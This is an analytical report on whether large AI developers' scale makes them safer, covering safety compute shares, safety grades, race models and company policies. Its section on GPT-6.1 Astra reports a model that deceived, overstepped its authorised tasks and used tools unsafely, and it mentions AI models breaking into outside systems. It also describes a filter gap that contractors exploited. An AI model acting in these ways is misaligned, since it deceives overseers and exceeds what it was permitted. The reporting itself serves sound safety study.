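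Much research serves both safety and capability. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both less dangerous and more useful to customers. According to Soni, when compute advanced both equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, and called its figures conservative for this reason. This choice can greatly change the measured safety share. Suppose that of 100 units of research compute, 6 go clearly to safety and 10 serve both purposes equally. Anthropic's rule gives a safety share of 6%. Splitting the mixed work evenly would give 11%, and counting all of it as safety would give 16%.

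Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to draw this line for rules that would limit the compute companies use to improve capabilities. They want a definition that still works when companies reframe their projects to avoid the limit. They accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify every case correctly, and would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. Anthropic's rule also leans toward overcounting capability research. PyTorchKR explains that outsiders would need the company's category definitions and a way to repeat the classification on a random sample of the work to check its figures.

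Even an accurate share would not measure safety. A developer may need only a low share if its safety work takes little compute, or may have a high one because its experiments are badly designed. The figure also covers only research and development, so it presumably leaves out the compute used to run classifiers on customers' requests. Some of the most valuable safety work, such as an engineer noticing that someone has left a filter off, uses almost no compute.

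### Whether safety work keeps pace with growth

A growing developer usually has more users and more capable models, and both can increase the danger. Suppose one request in a million is a serious attempt at misuse, and a filter stops 99% of them. Out of a billion requests, 10 attempts succeed. If traffic grows tenfold, 100 succeed, and the filter has to stop 99.9% to bring the number back to 10. If a more capable model also doubles the harm from each success, the filter has to stop 99.95% to keep total harm at its original level.

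In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that the speed of AI progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. If so, Anthropic's safety work has to speed up too, because METR found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a failure that helps test whether safety work keeps up as a developer grows. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A software setting meant only for internal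 use had turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that would have stopped a would-be attacker from getting a job.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent during those eleven months. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen conversations from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. The review supports this, although an AI model chose nearly all the conversations that people read.

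Anthropic's size contributed to the failure. A small developer would not have had 50,000 contractors at outside vendors, or one faulty setting that affected 133 million exchanges. Size also helped Anthropic investigate, since few small companies could run a capable model over that many conversations. Anthropic had already paid to develop the filters, but for eleven months they gave this traffic no protection. Its safety budget and share of compute would have been almost the same whether the filters were on or off.

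The gap also made the company's assessment of its own risk unreliable. In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic did not consider the feedback platforms and rated the risk from its models as very low. It now says the risk at that time was low. It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. The Next Web reports that a few contractors also exploited a flaw on the same platforms to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained the model within 90 minutes.

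Existing safety work can also become less useful as models become more capable. Anthropic's clearest tests no longer detect gains in capability, and some test material leaked into training data, which can make results misleading. The company therefore has to develop new tests, so the fixed cost of safety rises as its models improve.

One company's failures cannot show whether danger generally grows faster than protection. A smaller developer might have no biological filters at all, and a company that never checks for gaps cannot report them. No rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. But the eleven months do show that a well-funded developer with an effective filter can still fail to protect a large part of its traffic.

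### Whether size predicts safety grades

Another approach is to compare companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, released in July, a panel of experts graded nine AI companies on areas including risk assessment, current harms, governance and information sharing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with a score of 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

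Epoch AI names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta as the frontier developers with the most resources. Four of them took the top four places in the index, and xAI came seventh. If resources were unrelated to rank, five companies drawn at random from the nine would do at least this well in only 4 of 126 possible combinations, or about 3% of the time.

The best-resourced companies tend to score higher. But there are only nine companies, and they differ in much more than size. The five largest are all American, while DeepSeek is Chinese and Mistral is European. Differences in law, language or disclosure habits could explain part of the gap.

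Resources explain much less of the difference in scores among the five. Google belongs to Alphabet, which is far wealthier than Anthropic or OpenAI, but Google DeepMind scored below both. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Changes in effort, or in what each company chose to publish, seem more plausible explanations than a sudden change in what the two companies could afford.

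The grades also depend on the experts' judgement. On the American scale that the index uses, a C+ starts at 2.3 and a B− at 2.7. Anthropic got a C+, 0.04 short of a B−, and OpenAI got a C, 0.02 short of a C+. A slightly higher score from one expert in a single subject might have changed either grade.

A high grade mostly reflects effort and openness. The index has ten indicators for information sharing and six for risk assessment, and a large company can more easily employ people to write safety policies and publish reports. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it had a broader set of tests and a variety of outside testers, and money can buy both. But eWeek points out that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. The panel gave Anthropic the top grade a month before the company disclosed the gap in its biology filters, so the panel presumably did not know about it.

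The largest developers' lead over the others is also little evidence that they are safe enough. In existential safety, no company got more than a D+, and six of the nine failed. The reviewers also found that the four top-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

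## How a growing developer divides compute between safety and capability

A developer that gains compute can use it to make its models safer but no more capable, more capable but no more dangerous, or both more capable and more dangerous. Suppose a developer uses 80 units of compute for capability and 20 for safety, and has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Suppose also that capability grows with the square root of capability compute, and that the odds of avoiding a disaster, initially 19 to 1, grow with the square root of the ratio of safety compute to capability compute.

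The developer then doubles its compute from 100 units to 200. If it spends all the new compute on safety, capability stays the same and the chance of a disaster falls to 2.1%. If it keeps the old proportions, with 160 units on capability and 40 on safety, capability rises by 41% and the chance of a disaster stays at 5%. If it spends all the new compute on capability, capability rises by 50% and the chance of a disaster rises to 7.3%, even though the developer has not cut its safety work.

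Putting everything into capability gains the developer only about 6% more of it than keeping the old proportions would. A developer without rivals might not think that worth the danger, but one in a close race might. Choosing to do so would be endogenous risk-taking, as when a bank that has diversified its loans uses the extra security to make riskier ones.

### A model of the race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager built a model of this choice. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assume that each developer buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance, which stands for capability, and safety. If Xp is the compute spent on performance and Xs the compute spent on safety, then:

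performance: p = B × Xp^β

safety: s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how quickly results grow with compute. If α is 0.5, the developer has to quadruple its safety compute to double s.

The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves s unless the developer adds safety compute. If θ is 0, performance has no effect on safety. θ could be negative where only safe products perform well in the market, and Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as a possible example. Experiments on neural networks support the performance formula, but there is much less evidence for the safety formula.

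The quantity s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so the probability that it does not is s/(1 + s), or 95% at odds of 19 to 1. In the main version of the model, each developer can cause a disaster independently, and the chance σ that none does is the product of these probabilities. With two developers at 95%, σ is about 90%. In another version, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

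The developers compete for a single prize. Each one's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance, so a developer with twice its only rival's performance wins two times in three. If the prize is worth 1 and a disaster costs each developer d, a developer's expected payoff is:

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp)

A disaster destroys the prize and causes the developer a further loss d, so every developer has some reason to spend on safety. But d includes only the developer's own losses, so uninsured harm doesn't affect its choice. The developer also ignores the losses its disaster would cause its rivals, and part of its gain from higher performance is only a better chance of taking the prize from one of them.

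All the developers choose at the same time. Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find the equilibrium, in which no developer could do better by changing its own spending alone. They tested their results on many combinations of values but did not prove them for every case.

### When cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous

The main result is that, with identical developers, a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if performance scales faster than safety (θ > α/β). Under the same condition, a lower price makes a disaster more likely.

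To see why, substitute the formula for performance into the one for safety:

s = (A/B^θ) × Xs^α × Xp^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, it multiplies s by c^(α − θβ). This growth makes the developer safer if α is greater than θβ, but more dangerous if α is smaller, because the added performance then reduces safety by more than the added safety work increases it.

A change in price could also change how developers divide their compute. For two identical developers, the best choices satisfy two conditions:

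r × Xs = α(½ + d) × σ/(1 + s)

r × Xp = β × σ × [¼ − θ(½ + d)/(1 + s)]

In the condition for Xs, the developer weighs the cost of safety compute against the losses it prevents. In the condition for Xp, it weighs the cost of performance compute against the benefit of a better chance of winning, minus the extra danger. The price of compute appears only on the left side of each condition. So if the price fell to a quarter and the odds s stayed the same, each developer would buy four times as much compute for both purposes. But that would multiply the odds by 4^(α − θβ), so they stay the same only if α equals θβ. The odds rise if α is greater than θβ and fall if it is smaller. Developers adjust their split in response, which reduces the change but doesn't reverse it.

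The table shows one case on each side of the condition. In both, α and β are 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1. Each developer loses as much from a disaster as the prize is worth, B is 1, and A is set so that each of the two developers starts with a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The price of compute then falls by three-quarters.

| After the price falls by three-quarters | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
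|---|---|---|
| Safety compute | 3.3 times as much | 4.6 times as much |
| Performance compute | 4.2 times as much | 3.4 times as much |
| Safety's share of compute | from 26% to 21% | from 35% to 42% |
| Each developer's chance of causing a disaster | from 5% to 4.0% | from 5% to 5.8% |
| Chance of any disaster | from 9.8% to 7.9% | from 9.8% to 11.3% |

When θ is 0.5, safety gets a smaller share of the compute, but the race becomes safer. When θ is 1.5, the race becomes more dangerous even though the developers respond to the growing danger by giving safety a larger share. So a change over time in the share of compute a developer gives to safety, such as Anthropic's 6% of research compute, would not show whether growth was making the developer safer.

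Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite one experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as the models grew, which suggests that safety can sometimes keep up. But those models date from 2022 and only answered questions, and a model that acts by itself for hours has many more ways to go wrong.

### When only one developer gets cheaper compute

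Progress in chipmaking can lower the price for everyone, but economies of scale lower costs mainly for the largest developer. In the model, they work like a subsidy to that developer.

Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes the chance of a disaster arbitrarily small, provided that a disaster harms the developers. The rivals nearly stop competing, so the favoured developer can win without pushing performance and can spend its subsidised compute on safety. Unless θ is low, however, a modest subsidy increases the danger, because the favoured developer first uses its advantage to improve performance. The danger falls only once the subsidy is larger.

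The safe outcome also depends on a fixed prize. If the leader wants more capability for its own sake, or can earn more from a better model after its rivals have dropped out, it has a reason to keep putting compute into capability. Frontier developers can clearly earn more from better models, so this seems a serious weakness in the result. Developers also can't enter or leave the race in the theoretical model.

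When each developer can cause a disaster, subsidizing the one that turns compute into performance more effectively is safer if θ is high enough, because a bigger lead reduces the competitive pressure on it. If θ is low, subsidizing the weaker developer is safer, since a wider gap would push it to cut corners on safety. When only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1. These results only compare one subsidy with another. In an example where one developer was twice as productive and the subsidy halved the price of compute, giving no subsidy was safest when θ was high.

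Helping the more safety-conscious developer does not reliably reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose one developer thinks safety is hard to achieve and the other thinks it is easy. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more worried developer is safer when their beliefs are far enough apart, but often makes a disaster more likely when they are closer. If either developer can cause a disaster, a large difference in beliefs no longer guarantees that helping the more worried one is safer.

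A safety-conscious developer can also be one that expects a disaster to be more harmful, which the model represents with a higher d. For many combinations of parameter values, subsidising the less careful developer is then safer. A careful developer that falls behind does not sacrifice much safety to catch up, but a careless one does, so putting the careless one ahead can reduce the risk more. Jensen and colleagues also found combinations for which subsidising the more careful developer is safer. All the developers in their model value safety only because it protects their winnings, and a company that cared about safety for its own sake could behave differently.

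### Whether customers or research should give up compute

A real developer also needs compute to serve customers, so it could take extra compute for safety from that use rather than from capability research. The economist Li Gan compared these two sources in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models one developer under a regulator that wants to minimise the chance of losing control of AI.

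The developer starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts. The regulator can delay any step by at most 12 months, because a rival might overtake the developer during a longer delay. It can also reduce the value customers get from the service over those 18 months by at most 11.5%.

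At each moment, the danger is:

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

h is the risk of operating at the current level of capability for another month, and k is the risk of each step up. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both. Slower progress leaves more time to build knowledge before the next step, but it also means more months at each level. In the main version, safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. Growth in total compute therefore speeds up capability research but not safety research, unless the developer raises safety's share.

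Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Because this figure is an assumption, the results are more useful as comparisons than as forecasts. If the developer raises safety's share to 14.8% throughout and takes the extra compute from customers, the chance falls to 58%. It falls to 51% if the developer does most of the safety research early, starting with more than a third of its compute and returning to 5% by the halfway point. Knowledge gained early reduces all the later danger, and customers lose less because the developer still has relatively little compute. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, the same early research lowers it to 14%.

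Taking compute from research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that research will no longer need once the developer has finished. If customers could use all of that compute straight away, they would lose so much from the delay that it would be better to take safety compute from them now, but if they could use none of it, research should contribute too. In the main version, the answer changes when customers can use 63.5% of it.

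Capability research should also give up compute if it starts with more than about 64% of the total, because each percentage point taken away then causes less delay. Anthropic may be above this level. Gan calculates from its accounts that serving paying customers took at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. At least 73% therefore went to other uses in that half-year, which suggests that Anthropic should slow capability research. But those uses include free users, safety work and other internal work, so capability research may have received less than 64%.

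Anthropic's accounts are also relevant to the premise that a developer will use its growing capacity for safety. The company told investors that demand for its compute has usually exceeded supply, and that it is primarily a research laboratory. Gan infers that Anthropic uses compute for research when it could have sold that compute to customers, so it must value the research more than the lost revenue. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals. A developer's willingness to give up revenue for research shows that it values progress, but doesn't show how much revenue it would give up for safety.

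The model doesn't cover what a developer would choose for itself, because the regulator makes the decisions and the rival appears only as a deadline. Whether research should contribute compute to safety also depends heavily on how quickly extra service loses value to customers. Under the alternative assumptions Gan tested in the main comparison, the 63.5% threshold ranges from 37% to 240%, and a threshold above 100% means research should always contribute. In Gan's tests of rules fixed in advance, not knowing whether safety work also advanced capability caused much larger losses than not knowing how productive safety work was.

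### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Developers' decisions give some evidence of how they weigh safety against competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. The company removed the commitment in February 2026.

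The main reason, set out in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), is that total risk depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not determine whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that politics had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve alone. According to a report by the research organisation RAND that Anthropic cites, the strongest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, is not currently possible.

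Anthropic kept a narrower promise. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if its competitors all have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. The promise about a lead closely resembles Jensen and colleagues' result for one heavily favoured developer, since a company far enough ahead can slow down without losing its lead. That promise offers little protection in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners on safety.

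The critic thezvi considers the change a broken promise that people had relied on when making important decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that nothing in the new policy automatically stops a release, and that Anthropic no longer has to maintain the practical ability to pause. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which leaves the decision with the people who feel the competitive pressure.

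Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI were more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They note that the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards, and they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards. Still, they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think the company could have promised a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, which would have directly addressed the division of resources.

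The change is good evidence that a large, fast-growing developer was unwilling to commit to pausing alone. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic now does less for safety, because the company kept its existing safeguards and has since delayed at least one model. In a reply to critics that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company first had Mythos-class models in February but made them generally available only in June, after strengthening its protections against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks the company probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. This is his own account, and selected partners had access in the meantime, but a company concerned only with revenue would probably have released the models sooner.

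### Anthropic's plan to automate AI research

Anthropic also plans to have AI do much of the work of developing better AI. In its safety roadmap, updated in October 2026, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams as soon as early 2027. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic makes this the core of its business plan in its investor prospectus and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed.

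Amodei argues that Anthropic can improve the whole industry by staying at the frontier, because it can show that careful development is possible and others are much more likely to follow a leading company. According to thezvi, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin gave several reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety, including the huge amount of compute it uses to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that this was ordinary business and had begun before Anthropic called for a slower pace. In thezvi's view, Anthropic will mostly slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, and its prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

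How a developer divides compute between safety and capability matters because automation can increase both kinds of work. Anthropic has automated some of its red-teaming, in which testers attack a company's own safeguards to find weaknesses. It compared the automated system with people who had competed for rewards to get past its biological weapons filters. Across 24 combinations of question and filter, the system beat the best human attempt 23 times and matched it once. It took one or two days, while the competitions took weeks or months.

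Other safety work is harder to speed up. Anthropic expects to have achieved most of its safety goals by the time AI can automate research, but its broad programme of security improvements has a target date of July 2027, and automation could arrive several months before then. In May, the company postponed part of an experimental security project by more than four months to free resources for the broader programme. It had to choose between the two projects despite having more than $100 billion in cash, probably because it could not get the right staff and systems quickly enough.

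The timetable does not specify how much compute Anthropic will give to safety or to capability. But the company recognises that the pace of AI development could become a danger. It plans to publish proposals by 15 January 2027 for how governments could control that pace, or explain why it has not.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already trained and had designed to handle complex tasks with less human help. The company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

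Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in staying within its authorised tasks and in telling users what it had done. She also said that in safety "there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Astra's test results are an example. It was less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, but it was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes tried to use outside tools in unsafe ways.

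In Jensen and colleagues' terms, this looks like a positive θ, meaning that safety becomes harder as performance improves. One model is not enough to establish the size of the effect, because the problem may have come from one training method that OpenAI could change. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision may have caused a delay of only a month or so.

OpenAI's motives are also uncertain. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, but notes that it followed months of scrutiny. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and entered an Australian health database that summer. A sceptic could conclude that the company was avoiding another scandal and would have released the same model under less scrutiny. Either way, its safety tests affected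 a decision that cost it money.

Shelving a model stops its release but doesn't necessarily reduce the compute spent on capability. OpenAI could have used Astra, or lessons from it, to develop the next model. Another decision from the same month may therefore matter more for the balance between safety and capability. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI also said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks involving external tools, which directly slowed one kind of capability work while the company strengthened its safeguards.

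## Whether fewer developers means less racing

Another argument for large developers is that economies of scale leave room for only a few of them, and a few developers would race less than many. With less pressure to race, each could take more care. High fixed costs do favour a small number of developers, although by late 2024 they had not kept out companies willing to pay them. Most of what is known about the rest of the argument comes from theoretical models, whose results depend on their assumptions about the danger and the prize for winning.

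### The original model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that many later papers cite. In it, n developers compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A developer's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' safety levels.

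The parameter μ determines how much ability counts compared with risk-taking. If μ is 5, a very able developer can beat a weak one without giving up any safety, but if μ is close to 0, developers can get ahead only by cutting safety.

A developer's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the developer doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

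In the simplest case, no developer knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. But the developer would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when:

s = μ/(en)

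If μ is at least en, developers choose complete safety. The table gives the chance of a disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each developer knows | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In every row, a disaster is more likely when there are more developers and when they have more information. Information adds to the risk because a developer has a reason to gamble if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

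Adding developers can lower the chance of a disaster when developers know only their own capability. If e is 0.5 and μ is 1, going from two developers to five raises the chance from 56% to 72%. If μ is 5 instead, the same change lowers it from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak developers take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five.

### Close rivals and distant ones

Frontier developers publish test results and sell their models, so they know roughly how capable their rivals are. When everyone's capability is known, the safety level of the leading developer in Armstrong and colleagues' model is:

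s = Δ/e

Here Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the second developer, and s cannot exceed 1. The number of developers doesn't appear in the formula. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead of its only rival has a 90% chance of causing a disaster, while one that is 0.8 ahead of nine rivals has a 20% chance. Extra developers add to the danger only because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two. A merger between the third and fourth developers would therefore not affect the danger unless the new company overtook the second. If it became a close challenger to the leader, the danger would increase even though there were fewer developers.

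Two evenly matched rivals can be the worst case for another reason. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that each of N developers chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. A disaster happens if the loosest setting passes some unknown threshold. If there is no disaster, looser restrictions make a developer more likely to win. All the developers choose the same setting, because one that is stricter than the loosest reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer.

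The pressure to loosen restrictions is:

(N − 1)/N² × π/(1 + π/N) × α

In this formula, π is the value of winning divided by the harm of a disaster, and α measures how decisive a technological advantage is. A setting can last only if the pressure is no greater than the percentage fall in the chance of survival when developers loosen their restrictions by another 1%. A single developer faces no such pressure. If π is 0.1, the pressure with ten developers is 37% of the pressure with two, because one developer's small advantage is less likely to decide a contest among many.

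The result depends on the prize being small compared with the disaster. If π is 10, the pressure rises as the number of developers grows to four, then falls slowly. Polborn also finds that extreme recklessness by every developer is always a possible equilibrium, because none can reduce the danger alone.

### Dividing resources among more firms

Polborn later reached a different conclusion about the number of developers in a paper with two other economists, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). The paper models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely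 to cause a catastrophe. In Polborn's earlier model, restrictions used no resources, and another developer with the same restrictions added no danger.

The joint model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, firms expect to lose by achieving AGI but race anyway. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, they race because a catastrophe would harm them whether or not they took part.

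Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 100, and is otherwise worth 10 to the firm that builds it. That firm can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. If a rival is going to build it, a firm that stays out expects −20. If joining the race gives the firm an even chance of winning and leaves the danger unchanged, it expects −16. Each firm therefore joins, although all of them would be better off if none did.

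Economies of scale can leave fewer firms and give each of them more resources. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety changes at the critical number of firms. The Harris School of Public Policy explains that when there are few firms, extra resources can let them do more for both safety and capability. Economies of scale therefore help safety only if the market becomes concentrated enough. Otherwise, making every developer richer can increase the danger, as in Jensen and colleagues' model of compute prices.

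### Two developers facing a common disaster

A market with only two developers might avoid a race if each could see that the other was holding back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two developers that can each choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed and change it at any time. Safety, which includes alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Whenever the more capable developer is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both developers' profits.

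At full speed, a developer's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. Suppose the risk of disaster is a constant λ per year whenever capability is ahead of safety. If both developers race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow only at g(α − β), but there is no danger. Pacing is worth at least as much to them if:

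λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

If its rival will race whatever happens, a developer that slows to the pace of safety gives up (1 − g)α of its own profit growth and avoids the danger only until the rival gets ahead. The developer does better to keep racing if λ is no more than (1 − g)α.

For example, suppose a developer's progress adds 20% a year to its profit, its rival's progress takes away 10%, and safety advances at half of full speed. If the risk of disaster is below 5% a year, pacing cannot last. Between 5% and 10%, the developers may settle into either racing or pacing. Above 10%, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. A lower risk of disaster can therefore lead to more racing, even with only two developers.

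Between the two limits, both developers would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring this about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. The difference is only 1.5%, but a profit-maximising company would still choose to race.

Information about rivals makes pacing easier to sustain here. It has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where each developer decides once and uses what it learns about rivals only to choose how hard to race. Here developers can respond to each other, so one that speeds up risks starting a race. But if it can keep a new model secret for a year, it can gain half a year's worth of full-speed progress before its rival notices, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest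 that developers could benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their internal models.

This supports the argument, which *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* attributes to AI safety researchers, that having few developers is better because they are easier to monitor. But two developers that hide their best models could still be harder to hold to an agreement than five that don't.

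*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is less hopeful, arguing that even the threat of a larger catastrophe would not deter developers. If a disaster would ruin a developer whether it deployed its AI first or second, a worse disaster lowers both payoffs equally and so doesn't affect when it chooses to deploy. Fudenberg and Koh get a different result because waiting can reduce the danger in their model, especially if the rival waits too. Their model seems to better fit a world where safety research continues during a delay, but it offers little reassurance to a developer whose rival will never slow down.

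### How much the prize adds to the race

These models show whether having fewer developers increases or reduces racing, but they show little about how much. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate the size of the effect, using the same basic scenario as the study of whether customers or research should give up compute. In that scenario, a developer that spends half its compute on capability research takes 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe on the way.

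Three developers now compete, each choosing a constant share of its compute for capability research. If they survive, each has a company of equal value, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as one company, so the prize is half of the industry's total value. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize against that rival by 2.5. A developer that arrives a year before both rivals therefore has a 55% chance of winning it.

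Delay reduces the danger by giving safety research more time. Gan calculates how much one more month must lower the total hazard before a developer will accept the delay:

hurdle = r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, N the number of developers, κ the advantage of arriving a month earlier, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, the hurdle has these parts:

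- Discounting adds 0.25%, because developers prefer to be paid sooner.
- Shared hazard adds 0.50%, because each developer's research carries only a third of the industry's danger, while the developer keeps the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival.
- The contest for the prize adds 7.5%.

The total is about 8.3%. If a rule set the same research share for everyone, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because slowing down together would not change anyone's chance of winning. The table shows how each case affects speed and danger, with the safety share held at 5%.

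| Case | Compute for capability research | Months taken | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three, with an early lead half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three, with an early lead twice as decisive | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
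| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

In this model, developers race less when there are fewer of them. The hurdle is 5.0% for two developers, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. For a single developer, it is just the discount rate, as under a common rule. Going from two developers to one would therefore lower the chance of a catastrophe from 53% to 6%, a bigger improvement than going from five to two. But everyone would then depend on one company's judgement, and the model leaves out foreign rivals that might not wait 69 months.

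Making the prize independent of speed removes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and a common rule, or 91% of the gap. This overstates the contest's separate effect, because shared hazard multiplies every private gain from speed. If Gan removes the shared hazard first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap, and the two calculations average 65%. When the chance of a catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the gap shrinks to 21 points. The contest's share is then 69% or 20%, depending on the order of removal, with an average of 44%.

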